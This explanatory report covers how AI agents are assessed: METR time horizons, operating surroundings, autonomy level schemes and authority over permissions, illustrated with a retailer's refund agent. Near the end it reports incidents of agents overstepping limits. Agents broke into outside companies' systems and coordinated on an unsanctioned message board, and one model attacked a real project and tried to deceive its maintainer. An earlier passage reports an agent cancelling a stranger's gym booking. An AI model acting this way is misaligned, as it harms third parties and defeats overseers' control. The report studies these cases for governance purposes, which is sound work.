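1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where it has no reliable times.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs that cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, then finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

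The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The curve amounts to a rule about odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so if β is 1, the task must be a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% then has a 3-hour horizon at 80%. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the same agent's horizon is only about 7 minutes.

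These figures are illustrative, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company would need to know which of these groups its own work resembles.

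The latest reported task lengths are much longer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure presumably assumes a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the chart that Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 4 hours.

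Estimates of the longest horizons are unreliable because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest problems in the set. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

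The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help, although their lengths probably rely more on estimates because paying people to spend weeks on a test is expensive. Changing the tasks also changes the scores. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an earlier revision of its task set, the scores moved somewhat but generally stayed within the old confidence intervals.

### Whether a general score can place an agent in a workflow

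A time horizon is a poor basis for deciding where to use an agent in a particular company, because it doesn't account for how often a task is repeated. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A refund takes a clerk a few minutes, which seems well within a recent agent's horizon, but an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 99% right still makes 10 mistakes a day.

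The subject matter differs too. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes a METR task that involves writing code to process payments that arrive in different currencies and from different time zones. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. The task sounds close to the retailer's business, but an agent could do it well and still be bad at judging whether a photograph shows a cracked lid.

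METR acknowledges such limits. Witkin thinks the measure provides almost no information about wider automation, and in *Against the METR graph* he bases much of his case on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Software scores all of METR's tasks automatically, no other agents take part, and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR also compares its horizons to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do, rather than someone who already knows the job.

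AI seems to handle much shorter tasks in real work. Naam reports that at 80% success, it handles internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these with horizons estimated from a general capability index, which are 41 and 33 times as long. The comparison is rough, partly because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. A specialist may also finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, so some of the gap comes from how each source measures length. Even a tenfold correction would leave the index-based horizons three or four times as long.

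Models also struggle with work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A general score still carries some information. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though often with less robust data. It reports similar exponential trends in those areas but different absolute horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A large rise in a model's score is therefore a good reason to test the model again on the company's own work, although the rise doesn't show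 how well the model will do there.

METR has also proposed a cost-based measure, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on a person produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Those figures do not apply to refunds, but the retailer could similarly compare what each correctly decided refund costs with a clerk and with the agent, including the cost of fixing mistakes.

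### The agent's surroundings

*Dimensions of Complexity*, a section of a textbook on AI, lists nine ways in which agents vary. Three concern the surroundings: sensing uncertainty (how well the agent can tell what is going on), effect uncertainty (how well it can foresee the result of an action) and the number of agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for others. For the refund agent, the main differences look like this:

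| Property | Easier surroundings | Harder surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The warehouse has scanned the returned kettle | The agent has only the customer's photograph |
| Change | Nobody else touches the order | A clerk may refund it while the agent waits |
| Effects | Every payment request gets a clear answer | A request may time out after the money has gone |
| Other agents | None | Suppliers' agents have their own aims |
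| Reversibility | A clerk can delete the draft | The customer has already spent the money |

In both columns, the agent's function is to refund a £32 kettle. In the first, an agent that reads the record and follows the policy will do well. In the second, the agent also has to judge evidence, because the photograph may show someone else's kettle. The photograph takes a day to arrive, and if a clerk settles the claim in that time, an agent that relies on its stored notes will pay the £32 again. It can avoid this by checking the order again just before it pays. If the payment request times out, retrying might also pay the customer twice, so the agent needs to check whether the first payment went through.

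Suppliers' agents make deployment (c) harder in another way, because they respond to what the refund agent does. If it always accepts the first offer, a supplier whose agent records past deals could learn to open with a lower one. The refund agent's results would then get worse even if its model, tools and instructions stayed the same. METR's tasks do not involve other agents, so even a very long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent would negotiate well.

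An agent's skill in one setting may not carry over to another. Lassiter and Bent describe work by Felicia and colleagues on agents that reason about space. Agents trained at one scale fail at another. For example, an agent trained for surgical suturing, where centimetres matter, would fail at planning a city.

Reversibility affects how bad a failure is more than how likely it is. Zheng and colleagues compare an agent that commits changes to a code repository with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Both act through software, but people can undo only the first agent's mistakes, by restoring the old version of the code. In Zheng and colleagues' oil-field example, nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is installed down the well.

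Weak security in the surroundings can turn a harmless function into a harmful one. In its August newsletter, Holistic AI (2026), an AI governance company, reports that an Australian man asked an agent to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved its user up, and nobody could undo the cancellation. With that check in place, the same agent given the same request could not have cancelled a stranger's place this way.

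## How the agent operates: autonomy

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking did not choose its own goal, because its user had asked about moving up the waiting list. It did choose the method. Whether this makes it highly autonomous depends on what "autonomous" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways:

- Freedom to set goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a 1997 definition by Franklin and Graesser, in which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda".
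- Freedom to choose steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves stress that an agent can work out a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance.
- Absence of human involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a similar definition.

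These meanings can put the same systems in different orders. Suppose the retailer compares its old overnight script, the refund agent in deployment (a), and a new planning agent whose only instruction is to cut losses from returns:

| System | Sets its own goals | Chooses its own steps | Works without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight script that pays refunds by fixed rules | No | No | Yes |
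| Refund agent (a), which drafts for a clerk | No | Yes | No, a clerk sends every refund |
| Planning agent, which proposes projects and waits for a manager to approve each one | Partly | Yes | No |

The planning agent is the most autonomous of the three by the first meaning. The script is the least autonomous by the second meaning and the most autonomous by the third.

The third meaning is probably the most useful for supervision, because it shows whether anyone at the retailer could catch a mistake before the money goes out. Goal-setting would distinguish few of today's agents from one another. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) calls agents' autonomy "operational" because users still define the purpose. The World Economic Forum's definition covers both defining and pursuing objectives, so two assessors could give an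 agent the same rating for unrelated reasons.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts their levels, treats reversibility as part of agency. Requiring a clerk to approve a refund reduces the agent's autonomy but doesn't make the money easier to recover.

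### Older level schemes

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels describing how a person and a computer share decisions. At the lowest level, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 7, the computer does the whole job and then tells the person. At level 10, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

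In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the job into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The refund agent in deployment (a) is highly automated on the first two, because it finds the order and checks the policy by itself. It only proposes a decision, and the clerk carries it out. In deployment (b), all four functions are highly automated for refunds up to £50.

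The driving levels of SAE, an engineering standards body, run from 0 to 5:

- 0: the driver does everything.
- 1: one automated system helps, for example with steering.
- 2: several automated functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged.
- 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over.
- 4: the car drives itself in certain conditions and needs no driver to step in.
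- 5: the car drives itself in all conditions.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* that these levels depend on where the car may operate, who drives, and who takes over when something goes wrong. The scale works partly because driving is one fairly well-defined job. An office agent may have a dozen jobs, and its makers may not have thought of all of them.

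### The five user roles

Feng and colleagues base their levels on the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the agent has the same model and tools and gets the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does | In the research example |
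|---|---|---|---|
| L1: operator | Helps on demand, and acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Plans and directs the work | The agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked |
| L2: collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and the agent's output, and can take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
| L3: consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, but may have no way to take over | The user asks for a change to the plan and the agent rewrites it |
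| L4: approver | Works alone unless it meets a blocker or needs sign-off | Supplies passwords and approves consequential actions | The agent picks a report format and asks the user to confirm it |
| L5: observer | Makes every decision and works around blockers | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report |

L3 and L4 agents differ in what they ask the user. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, whereas an L4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

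Feng and colleagues don't consider higher levels better. They recommend L1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and L4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They expect the risks of L5 to outweigh its benefits in most cases, although L5 might suit a sealed test environment, or material so complex that people would only introduce errors.

A company applying these levels has to decide who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For the refund agent, this is the customer, who can supply a photograph but has no say over how the agent works. The clerk supervises the agent, so the retailer should rate the clerk's role instead.

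Deployment (a) then looks like L4, because the agent prepares the case alone and the clerk signs it off. If the clerk can rewrite the draft, the deployment also partly fits L2. Deployment (b) is L4 for large claims, because a clerk approves them. The two deployments can therefore get the same level, even though (b) pays some claims without anyone checking them.

Shorter labels are no clearer, because sources define them differently. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports three models that the McKinsey consultant Sagar Shah set out at a conference. With a "human in command", the agent takes no binding action without sign-off. With a "human in the loop", the person can redirect the agent while it works. With a "human on the loop", the person supervises and steps in when needed. But on a 2021 scale by Simmler and Frischknecht, which Cihon and colleagues reproduce, "in the loop"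 means that a person approves the action. Deployment (a) would be "in command" in Shah's models and "in the loop" on the 2021 scale, so a register should record what the clerk actually does.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of driving automation to AI agents in general. The "principal" is the person, group or, in some cases, other AI system that directs the agent.

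| Level | What the system can do alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1: restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
| A.2: partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: high | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
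| A.5: full | All tasks | Nothing |

This scale does separate the two refund deployments. Deployment (a) is roughly A.3, because the clerk makes the critical decision. Deployment (b) is closer to A.4, because the agent handles the whole case if the claim is £50 or less.

In their own examples, ChatGPT-3.5 is at A.2, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are at A.3, and a Waymo car is at A.4. AlphaGo's rating depends heavily on where the task begins and ends. Nobody helps it choose a move, but people start and finish the games and deal with technical problems. An assessor who counted only the moves could reasonably rate it higher.

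Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider A.5 a desirable goal, because the principal loses control. They make an exception for a system whose effects are fully contained and whose capabilities are limited and robustly aligned.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) rates the agents in its study on a different scale, which was proposed by Mirsky and has six levels. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks alone, while an L3 agent can also recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. Learning when to ask for help therefore moves an agent up Mirsky's scale, whereas starting to consult its user moves it down Feng and colleagues' scale. Because of this difference, "Level 3" means little unless the assessor names the scale.

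### Whether autonomy is a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and surroundings. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which developers design it to work without its user.
2. Developers can keep the model, tools and surroundings fixed and still change when the agent turns to its user. The research example describes five ways to do so.
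3. Two equally capable agents can therefore differ in autonomy. A highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, and a weaker one may run alone on a simple task.
4. So capability doesn't settle how autonomous an agent is. Developers can decide that separately.

Premise 2 seems right, since a user of Claude Code can change how often it asks for approval without changing the model. Premise 1, which puts design into the definition, is easier to dispute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as something the model, the user and the product jointly produce in a deployment. Claude may stop to ask a question when it could have carried on, and users may differ in how closely they watch it. On this view, developers control only part of an agent's autonomy and can't determine the rest from its design.

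Feng and colleagues could reply that some design choices apply however the model or the user behaves. If the payment system blocks any refund without a clerk's approval, neither the model nor a user who trusts it can change that.

Some levels also require the agent to have particular abilities. An L3 agent has to work out when to consult its user and what the user is well placed to answer, and an L4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list these as open questions. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owner. Their developers couldn't have made them good at consulting just by choosing L3. A fixed rule such as the £50 limit avoids this difficulty because the payment system determines when a clerk gets involved.

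Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy, called an assisted evaluation, whose result also depends on the agent's capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help from a user. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as L5. Otherwise the user becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes, and the involvement it needed determines its level.

Suppose the retailer sets the threshold at 95% and tests an agent that pays refunds unattended but gets only 80% right. The agent fails the first round but passes once a clerk advises it, so it is rated L3. In real use it has no clerk, so it operates at L5 and performs poorly. The test result is useful because it shows how much supervision the agent needs, but the retailer also needs to record how much supervision the agent has in use.

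The claim holds better for reducing autonomy than for raising it. A developer can nearly always reduce autonomy by adding an approval step. Raising it is just as easy in principle, but the results depend on what the agent can do. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil similarly hold that an agent's capability informs but doesn't determine the level of autonomy it may have.

### Agents that don't fit on one level

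Many agents act freely in one part of a job and ask for approval in another. The refund agent in deployment (b), for example, pays small claims on its own but asks before paying large ones. Giving the whole job a single autonomy level would either hide the unsupervised payments or make it look as if the agent is never supervised.

Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Two of them, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one subagent that involved a person, while the subagents that carried out the work ran without human involvement. Under the scoring rules, mixed designs belong in the middle category for human involvement. Yet the final scores placed Dream Team in the most autonomous category and GraphRAG in the least autonomous.

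The obvious fix is to rate each subtask separately. *Soei* (2026) proposes something like this for coding agents, with levels from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code within a policy. An agent gets a level for one class of task based on test results, and loses it if its performance gets worse, for instance after a model upgrade. Separate ratings would make the register longer, but the retailer could keep it manageable by rating only the subtasks that contain a consequential action, such as paying a refund, and leaving out order lookups.

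A deployment's autonomy level depends on the clerk's role, not on how well the clerk performs it, so the level stays the same even if the clerk approves everything. Suppose the refund agent in deployment (a) drafts 500 refunds a day and 10 of them are wrong. A careful clerk might catch 8 of the errors, but a clerk who approves every refund lets all 10 through, the same number as with no clerk.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge this. They conclude that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after a simple approval. They also worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. An analyst's scheme reported by IT-Online has a separate level for agents that act only with approval, but the analyst warns that review is effective only if it "remains a meaningful control".

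A clerk who approves every draft may be careless, or the drafts may all have been right. The retailer can find out which by slipping in drafts it knows are wrong and counting how many the clerk stops. That count is a better guide to the clerk's effect than the job title "approver", particularly when approval fatigue sets in.

### Criticism from human-factors research

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, made similar complaints before language-model agents existed. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy, partly because a system can be at several levels at once. People may supervise some of its functions and delegate others.

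Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Johnson, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), argue that autonomy isn't a single quantity. They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A refund agent with a weak model and no supervisor has little self-sufficiency and a lot of self-directedness, and an average of the two would be useless. They also think that levels of autonomy encourage designers to divide up the work when they should be planning how people and machines will depend on each other.

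Defenders of levels of automation reply that the levels predict how people perform. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest once the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In a 2018 reply to critics, Mica Endsley also argued that the level of automation is a key design choice because it affects how well people keep track of what is going on.

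However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator, so the effect may be weaker in complex jobs than in simple laboratory tasks. These experiments also predate today's agents.

Both sides could probably accept a separate level for each function. Onnasch and colleagues' results depend on which functions the automation covers, so they support separate levels better than one number for a whole system.

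### Memory, self-started work and long runs

An agent can become more autonomous in practice while its official level stays the same. This happens mainly because of three features of its deployment, and most level schemes record none of them.

An agent with memory across sessions can apply one human decision to many later cases. Suppose a clerk tells the refund agent not to ask a customer for a photograph, because the warehouse has already seen the broken kettle. If the agent stores this as "no photographs needed for this customer", it may skip the check on every later claim from that customer. Nobody approved that, and the clerk may never find out. The agent now involves people less often, although no setting has changed. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* warns that approval assumes a stable system, whereas an agent's behaviour can shift with its memory, permissions, model updates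 and the state left by earlier actions. A false memory planted by an attacker can affect the agent long afterwards.

An agent can start a task without a request from a person. For example, it might run on a timer, find late deliveries and offer refunds before anyone complains. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person who makes the initial request, so it is unclear whose role they would rate here. If large refunds still go to a clerk for approval, the deployment may keep its L4 label, even though the agent now chooses which cases to open.

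The longer an agent runs, the more it can do between human checks. If an agent asks for help only when it gets stuck, and each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 10-step run has a 90% chance of containing no mistakes (0.99¹⁰), but a 100-step run has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, so the real figures will differ. Both runs could be at L4, but in the longer one a person may discover the first mistake only after dozens of later steps have relied on it.

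A register can record these features in three extra fields: what the agent remembers between sessions, what can start it, and how many actions it can take before a person has to check its work.

### Measuring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues tried to rate autonomy without running the agents, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during the test. They chose the five AutoGen applications with the most stars on GitHub and five others they considered significant. Three researchers read the code and scored each application on five attributes, then agreed on final scores. The kappa below is Fleiss's kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two raters.

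| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous | Applications scored low / middle / high | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed interactions between agents | Interactions with no set end | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
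| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

Overall kappa was 0.64. The raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes the code harder to review.

The raters put seven of the ten applications in the most autonomous category for human involvement, although at least one of them, Dream Team, involves a person through one subagent. The sample is small and consists of open-source projects aimed at developers. Several are platforms on which other people build agents, so the final products may behave differently. The first two attributes measure what an agent can affect rather than how much people are involved, so a combined score would mix autonomy with authority.

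Even the setting for human involvement can mislead a reviewer. AutoGen has a mode called "always", in which the agent asks for input after every step. If the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay when nobody answers. A reviewer who checked only the mode would record close supervision, even though the agent may be running alone. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

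### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic studied how people used its models between late 2025 and early 2026, with data from two sources. Records from Claude Code covered whole sessions but only one product. A sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface (API) covered many customers' agents, but Anthropic could only look at each call separately.

The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do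 the same unsupervised work in less time.

Supervision changed with experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users stepped in more often, even though a scale based on approvals would show them giving up control. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the experienced users may have been different from the start. The approval data covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was a very heavy user. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction.

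Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. It's unclear whether it stopped at the right moments.

For the API sample, Claude judged each call from its context. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Across the sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop. These three figures are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. It was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible.

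A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports average use of 20 hours a week, but this is a poor measure of autonomy because a person could spend those hours approving every step or barely checking the agent's work.

Claude also scored the API calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the two scores often differed. Routine system checks that agents ran on a timer averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic could not tell whether those trades went through, which depends on what each customer had allowed its agent to do.

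## What the agent is permitted to do: authority

Authority is what an organisation permits an agent to do. It covers the agent's access rights and any right to speak or make commitments on the organisation's behalf. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) defines authority as what an agent may do and autonomy as how independently it may exercise that authority.

The World Economic Forum published a playbook in May 2026 that splits authority into several kinds. A refund agent could have all of them:

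- read: open a customer's order history
- write: mark an order as returned
- execute: start a job that recalculates stock levels
- communicate: email a customer
- transact: pay a refund
- represent the retailer: deal with customers and suppliers in its name
- bind the retailer: agree to keep a supplier's faulty kettles in return for a discount

Software can control the first five fairly well, because each goes through a tool that the retailer can restrict. Binding commitments are harder to control because an agent may be able to make one just by writing a message. If the agent in deployment (b) writes its own emails, it can promise a customer £500 even though the payment system would stop it from paying more than £50. The Forum treats an agent as having authority to make binding commitments only where the organisation has explicitly granted it. But the customer can't see what the retailer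 granted, and might reasonably expect the £500. The retailer could reduce this risk by having a clerk read any email that offers money.

### Crossing authority with autonomy

An agent can have a lot of autonomy and little authority, or the reverse:

| | Low authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | Refund agent (a) reads orders and drafts refunds, and a clerk sends each one | A payments agent prepares supplier payments of up to £100,000, and a finance manager approves each one |
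| High autonomy | A research agent works all night and chooses its own searches, but can only read | An agent pays suppliers' invoices of up to £100,000 by itself |

The research agent and the supervised payments agent need different controls, although a single scale of "power" might place both in the middle. Nobody watches the research agent, so the retailer should limit what it can read. The payments agent could do far more damage, so its safety depends mostly on the approval step.

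Read-only access can still cause harm. The research agent could read salary records, and its web searches send text outside the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that permission to read one page shouldn't give a browser agent authority to submit forms or send data out.

The payments agent belongs in the low-autonomy row only if something enforces the approval. If the agent is instructed to ask the finance manager for approval but the payment system would accept a request without it, the agent can still pay £100,000 alone. A register should therefore record each permission together with whatever enforces it.

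### ExxonMobil's allowed levels

The ExxonMobil framework rates an agent's capability from C1 to C5, then separately assigns it an allowed level from A1 to A5. The company calls the A levels "allowed autonomy", but they also limit authority, since an agent at A2 is not allowed to act.

| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | Lowest capability that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: "hands on" | Carry out the work, calling the agent for parts of it | One small task each time someone calls it | C1 |
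| A2: "instructions on" | Give instructions, make the decisions and act on them | Analyse and recommend | C2 |
| A3: "eyes on" | Supervise | Carry out a workflow, provided that people approve its actions, can reverse them, or have other safeguards in place | C3 |
| A4: "mind on" | Set goals and limits, and deal with exceptions | Carry out open-ended work without approval for each step, including irreversible actions | C4 |
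| A5: "mind off" | Set policies | Run an operation within those policies | C5 |

The level also affects what kind of mistake to expect. A mistake at A2 is bad advice, which a person may catch, while a mistake at A3 is an unwanted action. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at A4 to come more often from a badly specified goal than from a badly executed step.

The decision procedure goes like this:

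1. Assess the agent's capability. This sets the highest level that the company may consider, so a C4 agent can get A4 at most.
2. Assess the risk of using the agent at a candidate level. ExxonMobil uses the risk questionnaire it already had for other AI projects.
3. If the risk is acceptable, deploy the agent at that level. If it isn't, move down a level and assess the risk again.
4. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, redesign the application before deploying it.

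ExxonMobil's data-engineering agent, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is at C4 but runs at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data or waste a lot of computing power. The company still lets the agent act because people can check its output against the true data and reverse its repairs. A supervisor watches the results and approves consequential actions.

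A2 would also have worked, with the agent recommending repairs and staff carrying them out. A company could start there, improve its ability to undo bad repairs, and then move the agent up to A3. It could move the agent back down if conditions changed. Neither move would require a new capability assessment.

The company's oil-well assistant is at C3 but runs at A2. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Nobody can check its conclusions against a known right answer, and a wrong choice of equipment may be permanent. The engineers therefore make every consequential decision themselves.

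Both systems run one level below their maximum. Zheng and colleagues say this gap isn't always necessary, although they expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. They report how the company assigned the levels but not how often the agents then made mistakes, so these two cases are better evidence that the procedure is usable than that it is effective.

The boundary between A3 and A4 is also unclear for an agent like the one in deployment (b), which issues refunds of up to £50 without approval. The deployment is at A3 if the £50 limit counts as a safeguard, but at A4 if the lack of approval matters more. If it is at A4, an assessor who rated the agent C3 would have to forbid it.

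The capability cap seems too strict for simple software. The retailer's old overnight script would probably rate no higher than C1, which limits it to A1, where a person runs each task. Yet the script has paid refunds unattended for years, using rules that anyone can read. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, but their table of maximum levels doesn't include this exception.

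### Why capability should not set permission

The case for keeping the two apart goes roughly like this:

1. Whether an agent should have a permission depends not only on its capability but also on what a mistake would cost, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it.
2. These other factors can differ between two deployments of the same agent.
3. So two deployments with the same capability can deserve different permissions.

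Suppose one agent makes mistakes on 1% of refunds and each mistake costs £32, so the average loss is 32p per refund. A second agent pays suppliers. It makes mistakes a tenth as often, but each one costs £50,000, so the average loss is £50 per payment. The second agent needs closer supervision, even though it makes mistakes less often, because its average loss is about 156 times as large.

Companies already treat their staff this way. As Zheng and colleagues point out, an employee may be able to do a task and still need approval for it. They add that an agent shouldn't operate above the level of accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. The World Economic Forum also compares introducing an agent to taking on an employee, but warns that agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or concern for their reputation. This strengthens the case for limits, because an agent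 that overspends doesn't risk its career as an employee would.

Basing an agent's permissions on its capability would also cause a practical problem, because providers update their models often. An update could raise the agent's spending limit without anyone at the retailer deciding that it should.

### Agents that exceed their permissions

The argument depends on agents staying within their permissions, but a capable agent may find a way to do things nobody authorised. Two agents with the same permissions can then pose different risks, because one is better at getting around the limits.

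Several AI developers reported cases like this in 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the agents had reduced safeguards because they were supposed to be in an isolated test environment. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, then spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

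Other developers found similar incidents:

- Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a misconfigured test environment for the models' internet access. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports a fourth case.
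- Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies during security tests.
- The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test on a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it. The attack did not succeed.

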